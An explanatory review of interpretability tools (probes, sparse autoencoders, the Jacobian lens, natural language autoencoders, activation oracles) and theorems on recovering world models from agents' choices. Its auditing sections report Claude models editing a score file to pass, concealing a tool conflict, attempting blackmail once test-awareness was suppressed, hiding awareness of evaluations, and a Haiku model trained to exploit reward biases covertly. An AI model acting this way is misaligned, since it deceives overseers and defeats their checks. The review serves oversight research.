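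The fitted editors were much weaker. They included shifts along probe directions, the method an inspector would use to change a single variable. Many of their gains were too small to distinguish from zero, and 25 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task helped on validation data but did harm on new data. The reference edit shows that a correction can persist, but because it replaces everything the activations got wrong at once, it gives little evidence about whether a change to one variable, such as the door, would last.

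Yao and colleagues tested which components carried an edit's effect forward by restoring one component of the edited copy to its unedited value and measuring how much of the effect remained. In DIAMOND, the newest generated frame carried most of the effect, and in DreamerV3, the recurrent state did. In STORM, both the current state and the stored history carried it. An inspector who wants an edit to last should therefore choose which components to target based on the architecture.

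The team also trained one of the editors to improve the four predictions after the edited one, instead of the edited prediction itself. This raised the sustained gain in five of nine cases, most clearly for DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. On CoinRun, however, it turned DIAMOND's small gain into a loss.

### One interface for several architectures

These tests need similar operations on very different networks, and researchers usually rewrite the code for each network. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source tool that gives these networks a common interface. For each architecture, a developer writes an adapter with four required functions that encode an observation, advance the state, create an initial state and draw a sample. The adapter also declares which optional parts the model has,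 such as a decoder, a reward head or an actor (the network that chooses actions). An analysis that needs a decoder can then skip a joint-embedding model, which has none, instead of failing.

Every activation has a name and a time step. The inspector can record or overwrite any activation, run the model forward without observations, or replay a recorded run with an edit. There are adapters for the Dreamer family, IRIS, TD-MPC2 and several others.

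On one model, installing the tool without activating it raised the time per step by about 12%, from 202.5 to 227.4 milliseconds. Recording every activation took 6.7 times as long as running the model alone. Challagundla and colleagues had not yet finalised the hardware details or the number of steps averaged. More importantly, the full demonstration used only I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions, so it did not test the tool on an agent's rollouts.

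### Plans in an agent with no built-in world model

Some agents have no separate network that predicts the environment, so there is no rollout to decode. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such an agent. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent network, trained only by reward, with three layers that each updated their state three times per move.

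The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They first trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict these moves.

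The decoded moves usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, giving it 15 extra updates, the decoded routes came closer to what it later did. In individual examples, the network extended routes from both ends and replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

For the intervention, the team built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Success meant solving the level by the long route, which the agent normally avoided. Each figure is a percentage of 200 levels, averaged over five probes:

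| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Predicting an agent's future moves is not enough to establish that it plans, because an agent that follows a fixed habit is also predictable. The interventions are stronger evidence. However, the researchers added "never" to the short route at every step, so the edit might have acted as a barrier that the agent met afresh each time, without changing a stored plan. There is some evidence against this explanation. The researchers kept the direction in place at the start of the long route only until the agent or box had passed it, and in the examples they decoded, the rest of the plan changed to match. The evidence that the agent evaluated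 its plans was mostly qualitative.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified part of the missing mechanism in a separately trained network of the same design. The network's state consists of grids, called channels, with one number per square. In many channels, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The weights between these "path channels" extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and so encode where each move leads. Walls add negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. This mechanism is part of a learned world model and gives more direct evidence that the network evaluates routes.

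Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the channels for the next action redirected the agent at least 98.9% of the time, but this isn't evidence of planning, because even an agent that never looks ahead has to represent its next move.

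Taufeeque and colleagues also found that editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its next move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when they used a probe to make the edit. The probe had given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four more networks. But Sokoban suits this kind of inspection unusually well, because the network's channels have the same layout as the board. Researchers looking for a plan in a language model have no such layout to guide them.

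### When the rollout looks right but the agent acts on something else

DreamerV3's actor learns from predicted sequences of up to 16 steps, but when the agent is running, it chooses each action directly from the current state, without looking ahead. A decoded rollout therefore doesn't show the agent's plan, though an inspector may mistake a convincing one for it. The decoder and the actor are also separate networks, so they may use different parts of the state.

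Suppose the warehouse agent's decoded rollout correctly shows an open door and a route through it. The inspector changes the stored door state to "closed". The decoded door is then closed in 190 of 200 runs, but the agent turns right to avoid it in only 12, compared with 8 without the edit (all figures are invented). The world model uses the stored door state, but the actor must rely mostly on something else, such as a habit of turning left when it carries a box. Checking only the decoded images would miss this, so the inspector has to edit the state the actor receives and record which way the agent turns.

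LeWorldModel chooses actions by comparing rollouts as vectors. An inspector can add a decoder to turn these vectors into pictures, but the pictures may leave out differences that affect the distance to the goal and therefore the choice of action.

Even a perfect rollout helps an agent only if the agent can use it. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) studied language-model agents that operate desktop software with the help of tutorials. Results improved little when the models that judged possible actions could see the true future screens. In 2,116 failed attempts, the most common problem was that the agent could not tell whether the current screen satisfied the task. Better predictions would not have fixed this problem, although the tutorials may also have left less for the rollouts to add.

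## Reading internal states without deciding in advance what to look for

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. Probes for the door and the shelves would not identify agent B, the warehouse agent that heads for the charging point. To identify it, an inspector needs a tool that can reveal the charging point in the agent's internal states without anyone having labeled it first.

Three kinds of tool can, to some degree, read internal states without the inspector choosing in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders break activations into recurring patterns, the Jacobian lens lists words that a language model is disposed to say, and natural language autoencoders describe activations in sentences. Their output is a hypothesis about what the internal state contains, and the inspector still has to intervene to confirm that the agent uses that content.

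### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation vector, h, and rewrites it as a long list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild h from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries of f, and λ sets the balance between them. Designers keep the columns of W₂ at a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂. Each entry of f is called a feature. Its column in W₂ is a direction in activation space, and its value measures how strongly that direction is present.

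The list has many more entries than h has numbers, because a network can represent more concepts than it has units. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has learned three features: "door open" with direction (1, 0), "carrying a box" with direction (0, 1) and "charging point ahead" with direction (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) either as 3 units of "door open" and 4 of "carrying a box", or as 5 units of "charging point ahead". Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second. If the agent was carrying a box past an open door with no charging point ahead, the second reconstruction contains the wrong concept.

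Features also come without names, so a person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. For agent B, the inspector might find a feature that is active at the junction whenever the charging point is to the left, then disable that feature and see whether the route changes.

Several results in 2025 lowered researchers' expectations of sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on features instead of raw activations and tested them in difficult conditions where they expected features to help. The feature probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Features also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and poor-quality data until the team found simpler methods that did about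 as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard enough for a strong baseline. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested features on detecting harmful intent in prompts and got disappointing results on unfamiliar data. Linear probes did better, and in March 2025 the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

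These two projects are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Both projects also tested sparse autoencoders on variables that were already labelled, a setting that suits probes. The results are good evidence that an inspector with labels should use a probe, but weaker evidence about what an inspector without labels should use. An auditing experiment described below tests the case without labels, and sparse autoencoders did badly there too.

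### The Jacobian lens

A language model already has a vocabulary, so an inspector can try to describe the model's internal state using words from that vocabulary. The logit lens, an older method, does this by taking the residual stream at a middle layer and applying the model's output step directly, skipping the remaining layers. It works well near the end of the network but poorly in earlier layers, which may represent the same concept along a different direction from later layers.

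Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a Jacobian, a table of sensitivities in which each entry records how much one number changes when another changes slightly. For each layer they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

where h(t) is the activation at token t of that layer and h_final(t′) is the final layer's activation at the same or a later token. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. In any single prompt, the sensitivities mix a general tendency to talk about a concept with the use the model happens to be making of it there, and averaging keeps the general tendency. To read an activation, the researchers compute

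lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. Replacing J with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has two words, "open" with output direction (0, 1) and "closed" with output direction (0, −1). The activation (1, 0) scores zero on both, so the logit lens gives both words the same probability. If J turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), the scores become 2 and −2, and the lens gives "open" a probability of 98%, leaving out norm.

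The tuned lens also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps. Neel Nanda explains the difference in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. The tuned lens's prediction includes everything the later layers will probably work out from an activation, whereas a Jacobian measures only what a tiny increase in one concept would make the model more likely to say.

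### Swapping and removing words

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens listed "nine" at middle layers and "seven" at later ones.

To find out whether the model uses such words, they swapped one for another. Let V be a matrix with two columns, the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The team measured how much of each vector the activation contained, c = V⁺h (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V), and exchanged the two amounts:

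h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The swap leaves everything in h unrelated to the two words unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model normally answers 8, but after the swap it answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fits the new word 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. If so, swapping "8" for "6" should work at the same layers as swapping the animals. But the animal swap took effect at earlier layers, so the model seems to find the animal first and then use it.

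The same edit can also affect several computations. After the team replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 swaps covering 16 kinds of question, the model ranked the new correct answer first in 76 cases, or 101 when the team doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps failed more often when the lens had barely detected the original concept. Number words did worst, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens vectors for them are inaccurate.

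Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that can be made by combining a few lens vectors, usually up to 25, the J-space. To test whether it has a special role, they made vectors for concepts without using the lens, for instance by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same country. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part. In the naming task, the model silently picks an item, such as a sport, and then reports it. A swap succeeds if the new item is among the model's top five answers. In the two-step task, the new answer has to rank first.

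| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vectors' variance in the naming task and roughly 10–15% in the two-step task. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the lens finds something the model relies on, because the concept vectors came from a different method.

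The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. A model that writes down its steps relies less on holding them in the J-space, so the lens should reveal more when the written reasoning is short.

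The removal and swapping experiments also showed that some processing bypasses the J-space. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also breaks lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens. The lens is therefore likely to miss well-practised behaviour, including bad behaviour that training has made habitual.

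### How much the lens shows

During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens listed "realistic" at the sentence where the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" while it wrote the false values. In another case, Opus 4.5 ignored some fabricated search results without explanation. The lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed them, which suggests that it had recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through retrieved text. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading, and he considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

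Nanda is less convinced by an experiment on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. In a staged scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, it never did so in 180 runs. After the researchers removed lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. It called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, compared with 71% before. Nanda points out that the edit may simply have stopped the model from writing those words, and that this alone could have changed what it did next. The experiment shows that the good behaviour depended partly on these vectors, but not that silent awareness of being tested was the reason.

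Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps in the naming task had a weak effect in the expected direction, and tests on multilingual prompts succeeded. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes or because the model is less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so this control did not support the result as it had in the original work. Nanda still accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it, but he expects many false positives.

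The lens has vectors only for single-token concepts. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, so the inspector has to notice that they belong together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and in roughly the first third of the layers most are noise. The method also depends on the agent having a vocabulary. If the warehouse agent can only move in four directions, the lens can only rank those four moves. The ranking would show that agent B is inclined to turn left, but not that it is heading for the charging point.

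### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. In this theory, most of the brain's processes run separately and unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function. As further evidence, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

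Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory's neuroscientific version, call the finding a landmark. But their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), also lists differences from the brain:

- In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, which they call ignition. The draft they first saw had not shown this for the J-space.
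- About 25 active vectors seemed too many, given that most estimates of human working memory are three or four items.
- The theory predicts specialised workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model.
- The brain's workspace sustains itself through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers.
- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so it probably has no sense of a continuous self.

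In response, Anthropic ran further experiments, including one that blended the input vectors of two country names. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they settled near one country or the other. When the model went through a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time across all layers, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache take these results as signs of a limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

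The objections about feedback, bodies and lasting memory matter for the question of consciousness, but the lens could work just as well if the comparison with the brain failed entirely. The point about capacity is useful in practice because several words in a readout often name one idea, so an inspector who finds 25 words shouldn't count them as 25 separate thoughts.

### Natural language autoencoders

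A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. It consists of two language models, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start as copies of the model under inspection. The verbaliser, V, receives the activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average error:

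loss = average of |h − R(z)|², with z drawn from V(h)

share of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of |h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always guessed it would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training goes as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of what a language model would be attending to at the end of each of many text snippets. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4.
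2. The verbaliser writes descriptions for a new batch of activations.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the team measures its distance from the original activation.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors, while the reconstructor learns from the same batch by ordinary regression.

The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction, not clear English, so the two models could in principle have developed a private code. However, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

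Descriptions also became more informative during training. Results improved for all three Claude models studied on five tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from the description. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6. A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they measure progress in training rather than whether the tool finds anything that reading the text would miss.

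### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest success concerned an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It once replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language early and other languages hardly at all. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Open-ended tools are meant for discoveries like this, because nobody had a reason beforehand to train a probe for the user's supposed native language.

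In another case, the team rigged a code-execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that ideas of deception appeared only as it wrote the number. A separate method, which traces which features influence an output, confirmed that the model had calculated the answer before the call.

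The researchers also measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of their descriptions mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those it never mentioned a test. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4% (2 of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured rate, and steering the model towards test awareness raised it. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in its written reasoning.

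### An auditing benchmark

To compare tools, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found that the models that score answers during training share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the Haiku model knew it was exploiting such biases.

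Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. Typically, they got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description of this as a known bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, a sparse autoencoder had helped agents succeed, but only when its own training data included the invented documents. It may have helped mainly by letting agents search those documents.

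Several details weaken the comparison. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the Oxford study, and it could have drawn on them rather than on the activation. The researchers had also changed the grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rule undervalued it. The result also depended on the layer, since an autoencoder trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network named individual biases but not the idea connecting them. When agents could search the pretraining documents, which included the invented study, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

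The Jacobian lens gave a hint of the same hidden objective using fewer resources. In a model trained to have that objective, it listed "reward" and "bias" at the start of answers, even on unrelated prompts such as multiplication problems. Neither word appeared in a model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither. But Nanda warns that planting a goal often leaves a model preoccupied with the subject. A goal that arose by accident may therefore be harder to detect.

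### Invented details

Verbalisers produce many false statements, and the rate stays roughly constant as training continues. Most errors get the subject right but a detail wrong. For example, a description of a text about Korean history named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme are true more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

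All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up, but there is no such reference for claims about what the model is computing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a separate study, therefore avoids calling even an implausible description false, since a model could conceivably represent dogs while processing a baking recipe. The verbaliser is also a capable language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

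Interventions provide a partial test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of Opus 4.6's state as it planned a rhyme. They passed both versions to the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the resulting vectors. The model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

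Suppose the warehouse agent runs on a language model. At the junction, the verbaliser describes agent B as "taking the box through the blue door to the charger". The simulator has no blue door, so the inspector ignores the colour. If "charger" keeps appearing in the descriptions over the next few steps, the inspector moves the charging point and watches where the box goes.

### Activation oracles

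An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Its training examples pair activations with questions whose answers researchers already know, usually because an earlier instruction in the conversation determined them. The oracle therefore has to generalise to cases where the answers are unknown. Unlike a probe, it can answer a new question without a new set of labels, but it only gives information that someone asks for, so a question would have to cover the charging point for it to appear in an answer.

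The question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle fabricated an explanation about memorable brand names. In the same tests, rewording a question raised or lowered scores by around 10%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find an oracle's fabrications harder to spot than a verbaliser's, because the question gives the oracle something plausible to build on. They trained their oracles with a simple recipe on one narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

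### Choosing a tool

A Jacobian lens takes far less compute to build than a natural language autoencoder. Nanda's team built one for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end processors, using only four prompts. The reinforcement-learning stage of an autoencoder for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on sixteen such processors. The autoencoder then writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing every token of a text becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

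In Anthropic's auditing-agent tests, which Nanda also reviews, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders. It matched natural language autoencoders on some cases but did much worse on cases involving language switching and cheating on tasks. Natural language autoencoders had supplied some of the explanations that counted as correct, so that comparison may favour them.

All these tools require access to activations, so outsiders can use them only on open models or with the developer's permission. Trained natural language autoencoders for some open models are available through Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes the platform's collaboration with Anthropic.

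| Tool | Cost | Access needed | What it can miss | How to confirm a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Expensive to train, cheap to run; someone must label the features | Activations from a large body of text | Concepts that are rare in its training data, and ideas that connect several features | Check when the feature is active, then disable it and compare with a random direction |
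| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer, from a handful of short prompts; almost free to run | Weights, and the ability to compute gradients | Concepts without a one-token name, relations between concepts, practised behaviour, early layers | Swap the word for another, and check that swapping the answer itself doesn't work at the same layers |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two language models to train; hundreds of tokens per activation | Weights, activations and substantial computing power | Anything hard to put into words, and information held at other layers | Look for the claim at neighbouring tokens, check details against the input, then edit the description and steer |
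| Activation oracle | One language model to train; a short answer per question | Activations, and questions with known answers | Anything nobody asks about | Reword the question, ask it about activations where the answer should be no, then intervene |

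## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices and measuring its errors

An inspector who has no access to an agent's activations, or no probe that passes its controls, can still learn from the agent's choices. When an agent picks whichever of two goals it is more likely to achieve, its choice gives information about how the environment behaves. With enough of these choices, an inspector can reconstruct a world model and compare it with the real environment.

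### The theorem and its assumptions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a world model can be recovered from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. The proof applies to environments with a finite number of states and probabilities that do not change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, have at least two actions, see the whole state and always make the same choice in the same circumstances.

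A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Several simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. An agent achieves a compound goal by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

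For every goal up to depth n, the agent must meet a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent succeeds 50% of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The proof applies regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

"World model" here means a table of transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The table describes how the environment changes but not which state it is in now. The theorem is that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every entry P, with an error of at most

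|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it meets the bound for deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception, and they can include the serious accidents an inspector would most want to know about. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error for a perfect agent at depth 101 is only guaranteed to be below about 0.0045, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

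### Finding out how often a door opens

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the warehouse door has a button that opens it 70% of the time, and that the door closes again after each success. For now, the agent sees the whole grid. The inspector gives it a compound goal with two options:

- Step left, then press the button 20 times, with the door opening at most k times.
- Step right, then press the button 20 times, with the door opening more than k times.

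The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only choose the likelier option, and its first step reveals which one it has chosen. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution. As k rises, the best possible agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches the median, which is close to 20 times the probability of opening. The inspector can find the switch by halving the range each time:

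| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Agent's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 95.2% | Right |
| 15 | 76.2% | 23.8% | Left |
| 12 | 22.8% | 77.2% | Right |
| 14 | 58.4% | 41.6% | Left |
| 13 | 39.2% | 60.8% | Right |

The switch comes at k = 14. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of attempts, so the estimate is 13.5/20 = 0.675. With 200 presses instead of 20, eight questions would give an estimate of 0.6975. The inspector only needs to see the agent's first step after each question, so nobody has to press the button.

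A less capable agent switches less precisely. If δ is 0.4, the agent can choose either option at k = 13 or k = 14 and still meet the regret bound, so it may switch at 13, 14 or 15. This gives an estimate between 0.625 and 0.725. The general bound allows a larger error here, of 0.13.

To recover the whole world model, the inspector repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. A grid of 144 squares with one door has 288 states. If the agent has five actions, the inspector has to estimate 414,720 probabilities, which takes about two million questions at five per probability. An inspector who knows that the agent moves only one square at a time can skip most of these questions. The procedure also works only on agents that accept goals of this form, so it can't be used on a robot that takes only delivery orders.

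### A test on a small environment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the algorithm on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent had learned its own transition table from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and used the table to plan. The algorithm had access only to the agent's choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

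| Depth setting | Agent trained on 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Making goals deeper than about 50 barely reduced the error, but more training reduced it a lot. The remaining error is probably in the agents' tables, which better questions can't correct.

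Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the regret bound for any useful δ. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, which suggests that good average performance can be enough for the algorithm to work. However, the researchers had built a world model into every agent, so the experiment shows only that the algorithm can recover a model that is already there. The claim that agents without a built-in model must learn one depends on the proof.

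### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

Many real agents, including most language models, choose their actions partly at random, and few see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If an agent's choices vary randomly, the inspector must repeat each question to see which first step is more common. The extension also requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at every question would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would carry no information. The guarantee is also weaker. For the warehouse door with 20 presses and a δ of 0.4, the error bound rises from 0.13 to about 0.30.

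The result for partly hidden environments is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind warehouse agent that wanders at random will eventually stand in front of the door and press the button, and with no time limit, it will complete all 20 presses. Apart from the first step, it needs no skill. It must know how often the button works, but it doesn't need to know its own location or whether the door is open, and it can achieve a goal without finding out that it has.

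This happens because the goals refer to the true state of the environment. If they referred to the agent's observations instead, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The extension therefore gives no reason to expect that an agent remembers a door it can no longer see, the kind of internal state an inspector of the warehouse agent most wants to find.

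Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 13 openings in 20 presses" covers a huge number of sequences, one for every order in which the door could open or stay shut. The simpler version offers only two sequences, r openings in a row or s failures in a row. Suppose a perfect agent prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. If p is the probability of opening, then p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴, so p is between 0.68 and 0.72. The error shrinks roughly as log n / n. But precise estimates require long runs, and if p is 0.7, ten failures in a row would happen only about six times in a million. Ordinary testing could hardly establish that an agent is close to optimal at goals it almost never achieves.

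### What follows for an inspector

The theorem proves that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model. It does not show where that information is in the network or whether a person could read it there. Richens and colleagues note that it also does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that stored the right first step for every possible goal would satisfy the theorem, but, like the tic-tac-toe program with its table of moves, it would hardly have a world model in the usual sense.

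The result also depends heavily on the regret bound. An agent that bets well on how often a door opens must have information about that frequency in some form. The proof needs the bound to hold for only a small set of goals, but those goals are bets of this kind. An agent that is excellent at deliveries may never have faced such a bet, so its delivery record alone doesn't show that it meets the assumption.

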